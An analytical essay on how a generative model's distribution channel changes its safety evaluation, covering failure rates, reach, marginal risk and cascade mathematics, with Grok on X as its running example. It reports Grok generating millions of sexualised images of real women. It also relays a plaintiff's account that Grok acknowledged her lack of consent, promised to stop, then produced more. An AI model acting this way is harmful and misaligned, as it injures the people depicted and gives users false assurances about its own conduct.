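# How a distribution channel should change the safety evaluation of a generative model

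## What distribution channels are and what model safety tests measure

A generative model is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Developers usually test such a model before release by sending it requests for harmful material and counting how many it fulfils. That count depends on the model and the filters around it. The resulting harm also depends on where the output goes, which can differ greatly between two products built on the same model.

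A company could offer an image model in three ways using the same model file. In a private app, only the user who requests a picture sees it, unless they save it and send it to someone. Through an interface for programmers (an API), the picture goes to another company's software, and that company decides whether to show it to one customer or put it on a public page. The model can also run behind a social network account. A user requests a picture in a public post, the account replies with it, and anyone reading the thread can see it within seconds. xAI's chatbot Grok has posted images on the social network X in this way.

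A *distribution channel* is the route by which a model's output reaches people other than the user who asked for it. *Deployment* here means the model together with its instructions, filters, interface, users and distribution channel, so a company that moves an unchanged model from the private app to the public social network account has made a new deployment. A deployment has *built-in distribution* if it publishes outputs to an audience automatically or with one tap, as that account does.

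The number of people who see an item is its *reach*. *Amplification* is growth in reach after the first posting, because people reshare the item or the platform recommends it to strangers. *Friction* is the small amount of extra time, effort or attention a user needs to post or share. The private app has some unintended friction because its user must save the picture, open another app, pick an audience and post. Each step takes seconds but gives the user a chance to lose interest or reconsider. Built-in distribution removes most of these steps.

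### Release method and distribution channel

Much of the debate about releasing models concerns a different choice, between open weights and hosted access. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download open weights and run the model on their own hardware. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and users send requests to its servers.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that the decision about how to release a model determines less than people assume. Release determines whether a component is available, while access covers what people need in order to use it, such as hardware, money, a workable interface and documentation. Running Meta's open-weight language model Llama 3.1 405B locally, even at reduced precision, takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. A simple interface,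 by contrast, opens both open- and closed-weight models to people with little technical skill, some of them malicious. The paper gives the example of deepfake apps, built on top of image models, that minors have used against other minors to make non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude images of real people made or shared without their consent).

The distribution channel concerns who receives a system's output and is separate from access, which concerns who can use the system. A hobbyist can run an open-weight model on a home computer and show the results to nobody, while a social network can connect a closed model to public posting. Together, access and channel affect which responses are possible when something goes wrong. A company that hosts a model can log requests, tighten a filter or suspend a user, but it cannot do this for a downloaded copy. A social network can take down a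 post regardless of which model produced it.

### How a safety test produces a failure rate

A typical test needs a set of harmful requests and a grader, a person or program that judges each output. The evaluator runs the requests and reports the share of outputs judged harmful. When the test covers a whole deployment, the share of harmful requests that the deployed system fulfils is its *failure rate*.

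A safety test can produce very different rates for the same model depending on whether it counts images or requests. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a test with 4,703 requests and ten images for each, or 47,030 images in all. Two automatic classifiers grade every image, one for inappropriate content in general and one for nudity, and an image counts as unsafe if either flags it. The test reports both the share of all images that are unsafe and the share of requests that produce at least one unsafe image. If every image had an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, the rate per image would be 2%, but the rate per request would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The rate per request fits a user who keeps generating images until one is unsafe, while the rate per image fits an account that posts a single image per request, provided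 nobody repeats a request.

A grader that misses harmful images lowers their measured rate, just as a safer model would. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) used existing content-moderation systems as graders, so it also had people rate a sample of the images to establish which were actually harmful.

Evaluations also differ in whether they test the model alone or the complete system. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports results for seven image models on 1,184 unsafe requests with every external filter switched off, because the study was about how the underlying models tend to behave. For its September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 (a system card is a safety document that a developer publishes with a product), OpenAI tested the complete system, including filters, and separately counted the unsafe images that the system blocked. Only a test of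 the complete system gives a failure rate for a deployment. A weak model behind a good filter could do badly when tested alone and well when tested with the filter. Both kinds of test stop when the system delivers or withholds an image.

### What the failure rate leaves out

A failure rate does not measure how many harmful requests a model receives. OpenAI warns in the same system card that its results do not represent how often such requests come up in ordinary use, because its staff wrote the test requests to provoke violations.

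Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a simple correction, which is to multiply the failure rate in each category of harm by the share of real requests that fall into it. They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real traffic and hateful or toxic ones 0.14%. The products are about 1 fulfilled harmful request per 100,000 for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate, so a gap of less than three percentage points between two refusal rates becomes a sixfold gap in expected exposure. (Their printed results for violence and for sexual content do not follow from the printed inputs. Each matches the other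 category's frequency, so the two have probably changed places.)

The frequencies come from people talking to a chatbot and may not hold for another deployment. An audience will lead some users to ask for less and others to ask for more, so an evaluator who applies frequencies from a private app to a public account is guessing.

Yu and colleagues also convert a test result into an estimated yearly cost. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests by the share of requests that try to get around safeguards (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to legal action (0.2%), the yearly requests on a medium-sized platform (3.6 million) and the average damages (about $31,600). The result is on the order of $10,000 a year, which shows how a failure rate below 1% can carry a noticeable cost at scale. They offer the figure as an illustration, and several of the inputs are rough proxies.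 The calculation also leaves out audience size, so a copied picture counts the same whether one person or a million people saw it.

Safety tests also don't measure whether anyone posts the output, how many people see it or how long it stays up. Suppose the image model's private app and social network account each receive 10,000 harmful requests a day and fulfil 1% of them. Each produces 100 harmful images a day, so a safety test would score them the same. If the app's users post 5 of their images and the account posts all 100 of its own, the account puts twenty times as many in public view, even before anyone reshares them. A post that gains 300 viewers an hour will have 300 if it is removed after an hour and 7,200 if it is removed after a day. These numbers are invented, but running more test requests wouldn't reveal the real rates of posting, viewing and removal.

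### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

The best-known attempt to widen the test is Google DeepMind's *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), which applies an idea from safety engineering. Engineers once assessed a plant by examining how each component could fail and adding up the results. That works poorly where software and people interact freely, because their interaction can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that testing the model alone cannot establish whether a generative system is safe, and they divided evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the surroundings than the last.

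The *capability* layer covers the system and its technical parts, such as outputs, training data and filters, and includes the failure rate. The *human interaction* layer covers what happens between the system and the people who use it or meet its outputs, including who they are and what they are trying to do. The *systemic impact* layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, some of which appear only when very many people use a system. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

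Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their worked example. At the capability layer, an evaluator can measure whether outputs are factually accurate and whether they look real. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, since a video of a cat scuba diving is false but deceives nobody. Finding out whether people believe an output, or change their minds because of it, requires experiments with people, at the human interaction layer. How far false synthetic material spreads in public and how it affects trust in the media are questions for the systemic impact layer. Weidinger and colleagues maintain that researchers can anticipate these harms but can measure them only after deployment. They cite an AI-generated picture from May 2023 that seemed to show an explosion at the Pentagon. It circulated widely on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly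 dipped. A test of the image generator could have shown that it could draw a burning building, but not how widely the picture would spread or whether news outlets would report it as real.

A later experiment suggests how much the middle layer can matter. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading chatbots and had another language model rate its safety from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a user profile. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the grader saw the profile. The study is exploratory and did not validate the automatic ratings against human experts on any large scale, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

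Distribution channels span more than one layer of evaluation. Friction affects a user who is deciding whether to post, so it belongs to the human interaction layer, while reach and amplification belong to the systemic layer. According to the 2023 framework, systemic evidence from a finished rollout comes too late to prevent the harm. Forecasts and small pilots provide evidence earlier, but forecasts rest on contestable assumptions, and pilots can mislead because some effects change or vanish at full scale. A pilot with a few thousand users may also never produce an image that spreads across a whole country, even if the full rollout would.

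### How often anyone tests the outer layers

Published safety evaluations seldom test more than a model's outputs. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) sorted more than 200 evaluations that appeared between January 2018 and mid-December 2023, and most looked at outputs in isolation. The great majority dealt with text, few covered images, and none covered generated video. Drawing on that review, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 6% of evaluations accounted for human interaction and fewer than 10% considered wider context. These percentages describe the field at the end of 2023, although people sometimes quote them as 2025 figures.

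More recent surveys use other categories but reach similar conclusions. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates and 68% on single exchanges with a model. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) likewise describes current practice as centred on isolated outputs, and proposes measuring what a malicious person and an AI system can accomplish together. That would cover part of the human interaction layer, but it would still provide little information about an audience that never used the system.

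Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 sources published after release. They scored each from 0 to 3 for its detail on seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and sensitive content. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Some of that gap probably comes from how the sources were selected, because third-party studies were included only if they evaluated at least one of the seven subjects, while release reports were included regardless. The study left out effects on people and society because those depend on deployment, so even a survey devoted to social impact does not record whether anyone measured reach.

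Published work may understate what companies do. According to the 2023 framework, developers have long run user tests to improve their products but seldom disclose them. A social network that owns a model also already has view counts and removal times for every post. Whether it connects those records to its safety tests depends partly on incentives. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

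## The argument for and against judging a model by its channel

The neglect of everything after the output is a fault only if a model's channel should affect the verdict on its safety. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. Some harms grow with reach.
2. The distribution channel changes reach, and may also change how many people make harmful requests.
3. A safety evaluation should estimate the harm from the deployment that people will actually use.
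4. Companies should choose safeguards to match that estimate.

If all four claims hold, an unchanged model can need new tests and safeguards when a company moves it from a private app to a public account. A critic can accept some of the claims and still reject this conclusion. For example, they might agree that public posting increases reach but insist that the platform should deal with it.

### Which harms grow with reach

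The harm from a single output can be written as M + S(v), where M is the harm done once the output exists and its requester has it, and S(v) is the further harm once v other people have seen it. The channel mostly affects v, so it matters most when S(v) is large compared with M.

Suppose a model gives a user working instructions for a weapon that could kill many people. One reader with the skill and will to follow them is enough to cause the harm, and that reader may be the user who asked, so M is very large. Posting the instructions publicly adds some risk: if one viewer in a million were able and willing to use them, 10,000 viewers would give about a 1% chance of reaching such a person. But someone who asked for the instructions may be far more likely to act on them than a random viewer, so keeping the output private gives little protection. A private app could even be worse than a public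 thread, because a bystander in the thread might report the user.

Voice-cloning scams work the same way on a smaller scale. In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such scams don't need wide distribution. In one of their examples, a couple paid scammers 21,000 Canadian dollars because they believed their son needed it for legal fees.

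A false news image does almost nothing until people see it, so nearly all of its harm is in S. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the panic over the fake Pentagon explosion of May 2023 to the accounts that spread it. The hoaxer's blue check mark made the account look like a news organisation's, and several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers reposted the picture. The picture was poor, with fence bars that blurred into one another. Harm of this kind doesn't rise evenly with views, because one of the first ten viewers may be a news editor or a trader, and the ten-thousandth may see a correction alongside the picture.

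An intimate image of a real person, made without consent, does harm both when it is made and when it is spread. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) counts making the image, distributing it and threatening to do either as parts of the same abuse. An image that never leaves its maker's phone can still be used for extortion. Spreading it adds to the harm, but the number of viewers is a poor measure of how much, because someone who isn't a celebrity may be hurt more if thirty classmates see the image than if thirty thousand strangers do. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found 16,876 requests for such images on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan, about three quarters of them for pictures of people who weren't celebrities. It concludes that users mostly target people in their own social circles.

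### What the channel changes

Built-in distribution puts more outputs in front of other people almost by definition. One objection is that the original channel is irrelevant because users can copy an image out of a private app and post it anywhere. This is true of determined users, such as propagandists, who won't be stopped by thirty seconds of copying. In the earlier example, though, the private app put only 5 of every 100 harmful images in public view, including those from determined users, while the public account put up all 100. The other 95 images come from people who wouldn't have taken the trouble to copy and post them, so the channel does matter for those images.

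*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals use generative AI, makes a similar distinction between specialists who adapt tools with skill and effort and products that enable harmful uses "out of the box". Its example of such a product is Grok on X. Specialists can still do severe damage, so changing the channel will reduce casual misuse more than organised campaigns.

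In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) also treat a model's integration into other products, such as messaging platforms, as a separate factor from control over its release. They expect easy integration to speed up translation and content moderation as well as phishing and disinformation. An estimate of a channel's harm therefore leaves out its benefits.

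It is harder to establish that a public channel attracts more harmful requests. The most striking figures come from a New York Times report, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok's account on X posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, a fourteenfold rise. At least 41% of the later images were sexualised images of women, by the report's conservative estimate. The surge began when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

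The account posted publicly in both periods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the channel. Publicity from one of the network's best-known users could explain much of the rise. Imitation may also have contributed, because each public reply shows onlookers what to ask for and that the request works. An evaluator who had measured traffic in mid-December would have underestimated the number of harmful images in early January by a factor of about 14, even if the share of harmful requests and the failure rate had stayed the same. A forecast for a public account should therefore cover a range of request volumes, including a sudden surge.

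### The distribution bottleneck

Several researchers argue that generative AI will do little for disinformation because distribution is the main obstacle. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but they argue that it does nothing to lower the much larger cost of getting that content into people's feeds. The Pentagon hoaxer could have used Photoshop, or an old photograph of a real bombing. They make a similar argument about spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message for one particular person. Writing the message is easy, but it's hard to get it past spam filters and the protections built into browsers and operating systems.

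Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that an increase in the supply of misinformation raises consumption only if misinformation is scarce or people want more of it than they can find. Neither seems to be true. Many false posts already go unnoticed, and a small group of very active users consumes most of the misinformation. Unlike most people, these users look for it, often because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Improving the quality of misinformation would also have little effect, because most people get their news from a few mainstream sources and rarely see misinformation. To shift the balance in favour of misleading content, AI would have to increase its appeal by 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content.

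In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) revisited the subject after the 2024 elections and called the need to be seen "the main bottleneck". They also doubt that being seen is enough. One experiment they cite exposed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters to an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

The reassuring part of this argument depends on AI not reducing the effort of distribution. Suppose a false picture takes 1 unit of effort to make and 99 to put in front of an audience. A generator that makes the picture effortlessly saves 1% of the total, but one that also posts its pictures into busy threads saves some of the other 99% too. The Pentagon case supports this reading, because Kapoor and Narayanan blame cheap and easy access to verified accounts for the spread of the hoax. The platform's design had made it easier to reach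 people, so a poor picture was good enough.

It is uncertain how much of the 99 disappears. Automatic posting guarantees publication, but a reply deep in an obscure thread may get only a dozen readers. People have no more time to read than before, so a new false picture has to displace something else in their feeds. A change of channel also doesn't make anyone want misinformation or believe it more readily. Built-in distribution therefore undermines the claim that AI leaves distribution costs unchanged, but not the evidence that demand is weak and persuasion is difficult. That evidence is weaker for some settings, because Simon and colleagues rely mostly on research from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI-generated content could have more effect where little other information is available. The first minutes of a breaking news story may be such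 a setting.

None of this reassurance applies to intimate images. Kapoor and Narayanan describe them as harmful "even if they don't scale", and Simon and colleagues warn that excessive alarm about misinformation can distract from them.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, we can't meaningfully say whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people will use it. This challenges a reply that a developer might make even after accepting everything so far, which is that its job is to build a safe model, whatever other people do with the outputs.

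Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a model lacks the information it would need to tell whether its output will be misused. A phishing email may contain only a mention of an urgent deadline and a request to open a link. Nothing in the text is malicious, and the model has no access to the page behind the link. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, people running a disinformation campaign could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

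They make the same point about biological weapons, since most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology. They also judged, based on the models of early 2024, that the dangerous information was already online and that the laboratory work was the harder part. More capable models could make that judgement wrong without affecting the point about missing context.

The exceptions are outputs that are bad regardless of what anyone does with them. Narayanan and Kapoor name AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text, and they want models to refuse requests for the former. They originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery too, but removed it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured has consented. A developer can still make a model refuse all nudity, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile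 tradeoff, whereas refusing all requests to write emails would be hard to justify.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the context of deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask where to find the information that makes an output harmful or harmless, while O'Keefe mainly asks where to put the remedy. A refusal built into the model can be the best remedy even for a harm that depends on context, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own remarks on nudity show.

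The weapon instructions favour O'Keefe, because no safeguard on posting can take them back once the requester has read them. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case on the news image, because the same picture of a burning government building could illustrate a film proposal or start a panic, and the model has no way to determine which. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on training data, the model and the surrounding system, because each fails in a different way when used alone.

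A model that refuses every request on a test is reliable in that respect but not necessarily safe. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, takes this distinction from the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. A single component can be reliable, but safety is a property of the wider system it operates in, so a well-designed system can stop even an unreliable component from hurting anyone.

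The channel can also change what information a model receives. A model behind a social network account could receive information that a private app lacks, such as whether the person in a photograph is the user making the request or has objected in the thread. But having this information doesn't ensure that the model will act on it. Ashley St. Clair, a plaintiff in a case over such images, said in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that Grok acknowledged she didn't consent, promised to stop and then produced more.

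If a model's safety depends on how it is deployed, an evaluation has to estimate the harm from that deployment. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, with the harm in each possible outcome weighted by that outcome's probability. Deployment can change both the probabilities and the harms even when the model stays the same. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to cyberattacks, translating companies' capability thresholds into additional expected harm per year under different release conditions. Its inputs are illustrative guesses, so it demonstrates a method but provides no usable estimates.

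### Testing for the worst possible channel

Testing every model as though it would post to the whole world is cautious and avoids forecasting. This makes sense for open weights, because the developer can't control where copies run. It works less well for a hosted model, because no single channel is worst for every harm. Public posting is worst for a false news image, while a private conversation may be worst for weapon instructions. A standard strict enough for the worst case would also restrict every user of every product. For example, a novelist using a private app couldn't get a picture of a burning ministry because someone else might post such a picture from a public account.

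A more practical policy would set the same minimum standard for every channel for harms that need only one recipient, and require a new evaluation whenever the channel changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends explicit triggers for these evaluations, because a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm will follow. Moving a private model to a public account would be an obvious trigger. The policy fails if a company overlooks the change or treats it as just an interface update. A worst-case test would then have given better protection.

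### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

An estimate of a deployment's total harm may include harm that people would have caused without it. *Marginal risk* is the harm a deployment adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step method for assessing it. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the method showed in early 2024 that the marginal risk from open models was low in the automated detection of software vulnerabilities and substantial in non-consensual intimate imagery.

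The method was designed for open models, but its fourth step allows for other baselines, so it can also be applied to channels. Suppose the public sees 1,000 harmful images a day from existing tools. That number would rise to 1,020 if a company launched a private app, and to 1,300 if it launched a public account with the same model. The public account adds 300 images a day compared with existing tools, which is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to launch the product at all. It adds 280 compared with the private app. Only this second figure isolates the effect of the channel, so it is the one needed when deciding where to launch.

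Displacement complicates both figures, because restricting one tool can send users to another. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) suggests this happened for a time on one forum after the United States passed a law on such images. However, Conger and colleagues compare the at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women that Grok made in nine days with the 43,000 sexual deepfake videos on one of the largest specialised forums at its peak in 2023. A bikini picture and a sexual video are different harms, but the gap is so large that users switching tools could hardly explain all of Grok's images.

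Measuring marginal risk can also make a growing problem look small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns that the right baseline is often unclear. If each company includes its competitors' products in the baseline, each can call its own addition minor. Ten successive products that each add 10% to the previous total would multiply the original harm by about 2.6.

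*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that companies don't share a baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same concern about measuring new models against existing ones, especially with open weights, which nobody can withdraw. One remedy is to fix the baseline at a set date. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) goes further for language models by first estimating each scenario without any such model, using historical rates where they exist. A social network could do the same by recording how much harmful material circulated before it added a generator.

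### Matching safeguards to the channel

The last premise, that safeguards should follow the estimate, has some official support. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that the number of users could help define risk thresholds in future, and describes releasing a model in stages as a way to learn before full release. The objections to this premise are about who should act and what drawbacks acting would have.

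One argument against judging a model by its channel is that moderating posts is the platform's job. Narayanan and Kapoor partly support this view, since they want most defences to sit where attackers use a model's outputs, as email scanners do. But they also think developers should bear some of the cost to society of harmful uses. They had already acknowledged that relying on downstream defences can push the costs created by AI companies onto fact-checkers, journalists and platforms. When an independent developer sells access to a separate social network, the two can divide the work by contract. xAI both makes Grok and owns X, so there is no such division between companies.

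Waiting for removal also allows more harm. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported intimate image, and a post gaining 300 viewers an hour would have 14,400 by then. If the model had refused to generate the image, it would have prevented those views and the harm of making the image.

Stricter rules for public channels can burden lawful speech. A filter that blocks realistic pictures of politicians in invented scenes will stop some hoaxes and a good deal of satire. Adjusting safeguards to the channel can reduce this burden. A company can allow such pictures in a private app and add a label or a short delay before public posting, whereas a single worst-case rule would block them everywhere. But satire needs an audience, and rules that tighten as reach grows still restrict popular speech the most. An evaluation of a public deployment should therefore also count how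 many harmless requests its safeguards block or delay.

The strongest objection to treating public channels as more dangerous is that an integrated platform also has more control. It can log the request and the resulting post, slow the image's spread and delete it, while the maker of a private app cannot track a picture once the user saves it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that finding misuse afterwards is easier than refusing it in advance, because an analyst can review hundreds of requests from one account together.

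That control could reverse the ranking of two deployments. Suppose that the 100 harmful images the public account posts and the 5 that reach the public from the private app each get 300 views an hour. If the platform removes its own 100 images after three minutes, they get 1,500 views in total. If the other 5 stay up for a day on various sites, they get 36,000. The public account would then be the safer deployment by this measure, but only if the platform removes images that quickly. An evaluator should give the platform credit for removal times it has measured, but not for simply having the ability to remove images.

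Fewer views don't always mean less harm. In January 2026 X announced that Grok's public account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. According to Conger and colleagues, the restrictions didn't extend to Grok's app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. Restricting only the public account could remove most of the danger from a false news image, but making an intimate image is itself harmful, and the user can still save it and send it to the victim's classmates. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap to one model having several interfaces, so closing one leaves the others open.

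## Mathematical models of how content spreads

In the examples so far, every public image got a steady 300 views an hour. Real posts gain much of their audience when people share them, and each share can lead to more. The original post and the shares that follow from it make up a *cascade*. Researchers model cascades with much the same mathematics as epidemics. The central quantity in both is the *reproduction number*, R, which for content is the average number of further shares that one share causes.

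### The expected size of a cascade

Suppose R is 0.5. One post causes half a further share on average, that half causes a quarter, and so on. In general, the expected numbers in successive generations are 1, R, R², R³ and onwards. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, apply this reasoning to retweets and call R the "branching factor". The total has a simple form, because each share that the original post causes starts a cascade of its own, with the same expected size as the whole. If S is the expected size, then S = 1 + R × S, and therefore

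S = 1/(1 − R)

whenever R is below 1. Some calculations, such as the one in *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction* (2016), leave out the original post and so come out lower by one.

The same 10% cut in R has very different effects depending on where R starts:

| R before the cut | Expected cascade | R after the cut | Expected cascade | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
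| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.18 | 1.22 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.891 | 9.2 | 91% |

If each share leads to an average of R further shares, and R is below 1, the expected size of a cascade is inversely proportional to the gap between R and 1. Cutting R by 10% from 0.9 widens that gap from 0.1 to 0.19, which almost halves the cascade. The same percentage cut from 0.5 widens the gap only from 0.5 to 0.55, which shrinks the cascade by about 9%. A mild deterrent to sharing could therefore greatly reduce the spread of content that is close to going viral but have little effect on ordinary content.

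At R = 1, every generation has an expected size of one share, so the expected total grows without limit. Each cascade still dies out eventually, usually early, because the number of further shares varies by chance. The average is infinite because a few cascades become enormous. Above 1, each generation is larger than the last on average, and the expected total is infinite unless conditions change, as *Expecting to be HIP* (2016) points out. Even then, about 42% of cascades with an R of 1.5 die out by chance if the number of further shares follows a Poisson distribution (the usual choice for counting independent random events).

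Averages can also be misleading when R is below 1. With an R of 0.9 and the same distribution, 41% of posts get no reshares, and more than half of cascades end with one or two shares, counting the original. The average cascade still has 10 shares because a minority are much larger.

For a whole deployment, the expected number of shares is the number of original posts multiplied by 1/(1 − R). In the earlier example, the private app's users posted 5 harmful images a day and the public account posted 100. If R is 0.9 for both, the app's 5 posts lead to 50 shares in total and the account's 100 lead to 1,000. Limits on resharing can't make up for a large enough increase in original posts. Even if the platform switched off resharing for the account's images, the 100 original posts would outnumber the 50 shares from the app.

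### Measured values and uneven popularity

Most content seems to have a low R. *SIR-Hawkes* (2017) estimated R for individual cascades in three datasets. In two of them, the most common value was around 0.2, with a long tail of higher values. The third, which covered tweets about YouTube videos, had a second peak around 1.5. A cascade can start above 1 and still stop, because it runs out of people who haven't seen the content. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) studied two Twitter hashtags that previous research and news reports had linked to harmful content. The median R was 0.75 for #climatescam and 0.44 for #americafirst, which imply average cascades of 4 and 1.8 posts.

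WhatsApp data show how uneven sharing can be. In 2019, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, published an analysis of 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They joined the groups through open invitation links and collected messages from 60 days before each country's election to 15 days after. They used digital fingerprints to recognise copies of the same picture, and found 784,000 distinct images. Only about 19% appeared more than once, and the average image appeared 1.6 times. Yet some images appeared more than 500 times in Brazil and more than 1,000 times in India, and spread to over 100 groups. If every image had started a single cascade with the same R, an average of 1.6 would imply an R of about 0.37, and an image with a thousand copies would practically never occur. (Some of the repetition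 in India looked automated, so not all of it came from people passing pictures on.)

Applying the formula to an average R can give a badly wrong total. For example, in a set of 1,000 posts, 990 might have an R of 0.2 and ten an R of 0.99. The 990 lead to about 1,240 shares and the ten to about 1,000, for a total of about 2,240. The average R is 0.21, which would give a total of only about 1,260. If a safeguard cuts every R by 10%, the actual total falls to about 1,300, and nearly all of the reduction comes from the ten viral posts. A pilot that included none of them would measure a reduction of about 2%, and it is hard to tell in advance which posts they will be.

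Views are probably even more uneven than shares, because some accounts have far more followers than others. Schneider and Rizoiu assume that follower counts follow a power law with an exponent of 2.016. If that held exactly, the top 1% of accounts would have about 93% of all followers. Real networks are finite and somewhat less extreme, but a few posts by large accounts can still receive most of the views.

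The formula also assumes that each share acts independently, but people may be more likely to share something after several friends have, an effect called social reinforcement. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025) model this in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* by adjusting how much repeated exposure matters. Earlier theory held that content needing reinforcement should spread more in tightly knit networks, where people hear the same thing from several friends, and that other content should spread more through random links. If someone shares a rumour only after hearing it from three friends, stopping one of those friends from sharing it also stops that person, so a small amount of friction could reduce sharing more than the formula predicts.

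According to *Expecting to be HIP*, most popular items online depend on a continuing mixture of resharing and outside attention. News reports and platform recommendations can keep restarting a cascade that would otherwise have died out. Lowering R makes each restart smaller but doesn't prevent it.

### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

De Freitas Melo and colleagues used the groups they had joined to test *forwarding limits*, which cap how many chats or groups a user can forward a message to at once. They built a network for each country by linking groups that shared a member, then simulated a false message spreading through it. At the start, one user has the message and everyone else is "susceptible", meaning they haven't received it. A user who receives the message becomes "exposed", and one who starts passing it on becomes "infected". In each round, infected users have a certain chance of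 sending the message to their groups, up to the limit, which exposes everyone in those groups. Each exposed user then has a certain chance of becoming infected.

The main runs set both chances at 10% and compared limits of 5 groups (WhatsApp's limit at the time), 20 (its previous limit) and 256 (the limit for broadcast lists). The message reached the entire network within about 60 rounds under every limit. In further runs with more and less infectious messages, lower limits did delay full spread. The delay is given as about tenfold in the study's results section, but as up to a hundredfold compared with the limit of 256 in its conclusion.

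Highly infectious messages got through because a limit can stop a message only if it brings R below 1. Suppose everyone who forwards a message sends it to as many groups as the limit allows, and each group has 60 members who aren't in the others. One person can then reach 1,200 people under a limit of 20 groups, or 300 under a limit of 5. If one recipient in 500 forwards the message, lowering the limit from 20 to 5 cuts R from 2.4 to 0.6, and the message stops after an average of 2.5 senders. If one recipient in ten forwards it, the same change cuts R from 120 to 30, and the message keeps spreading.

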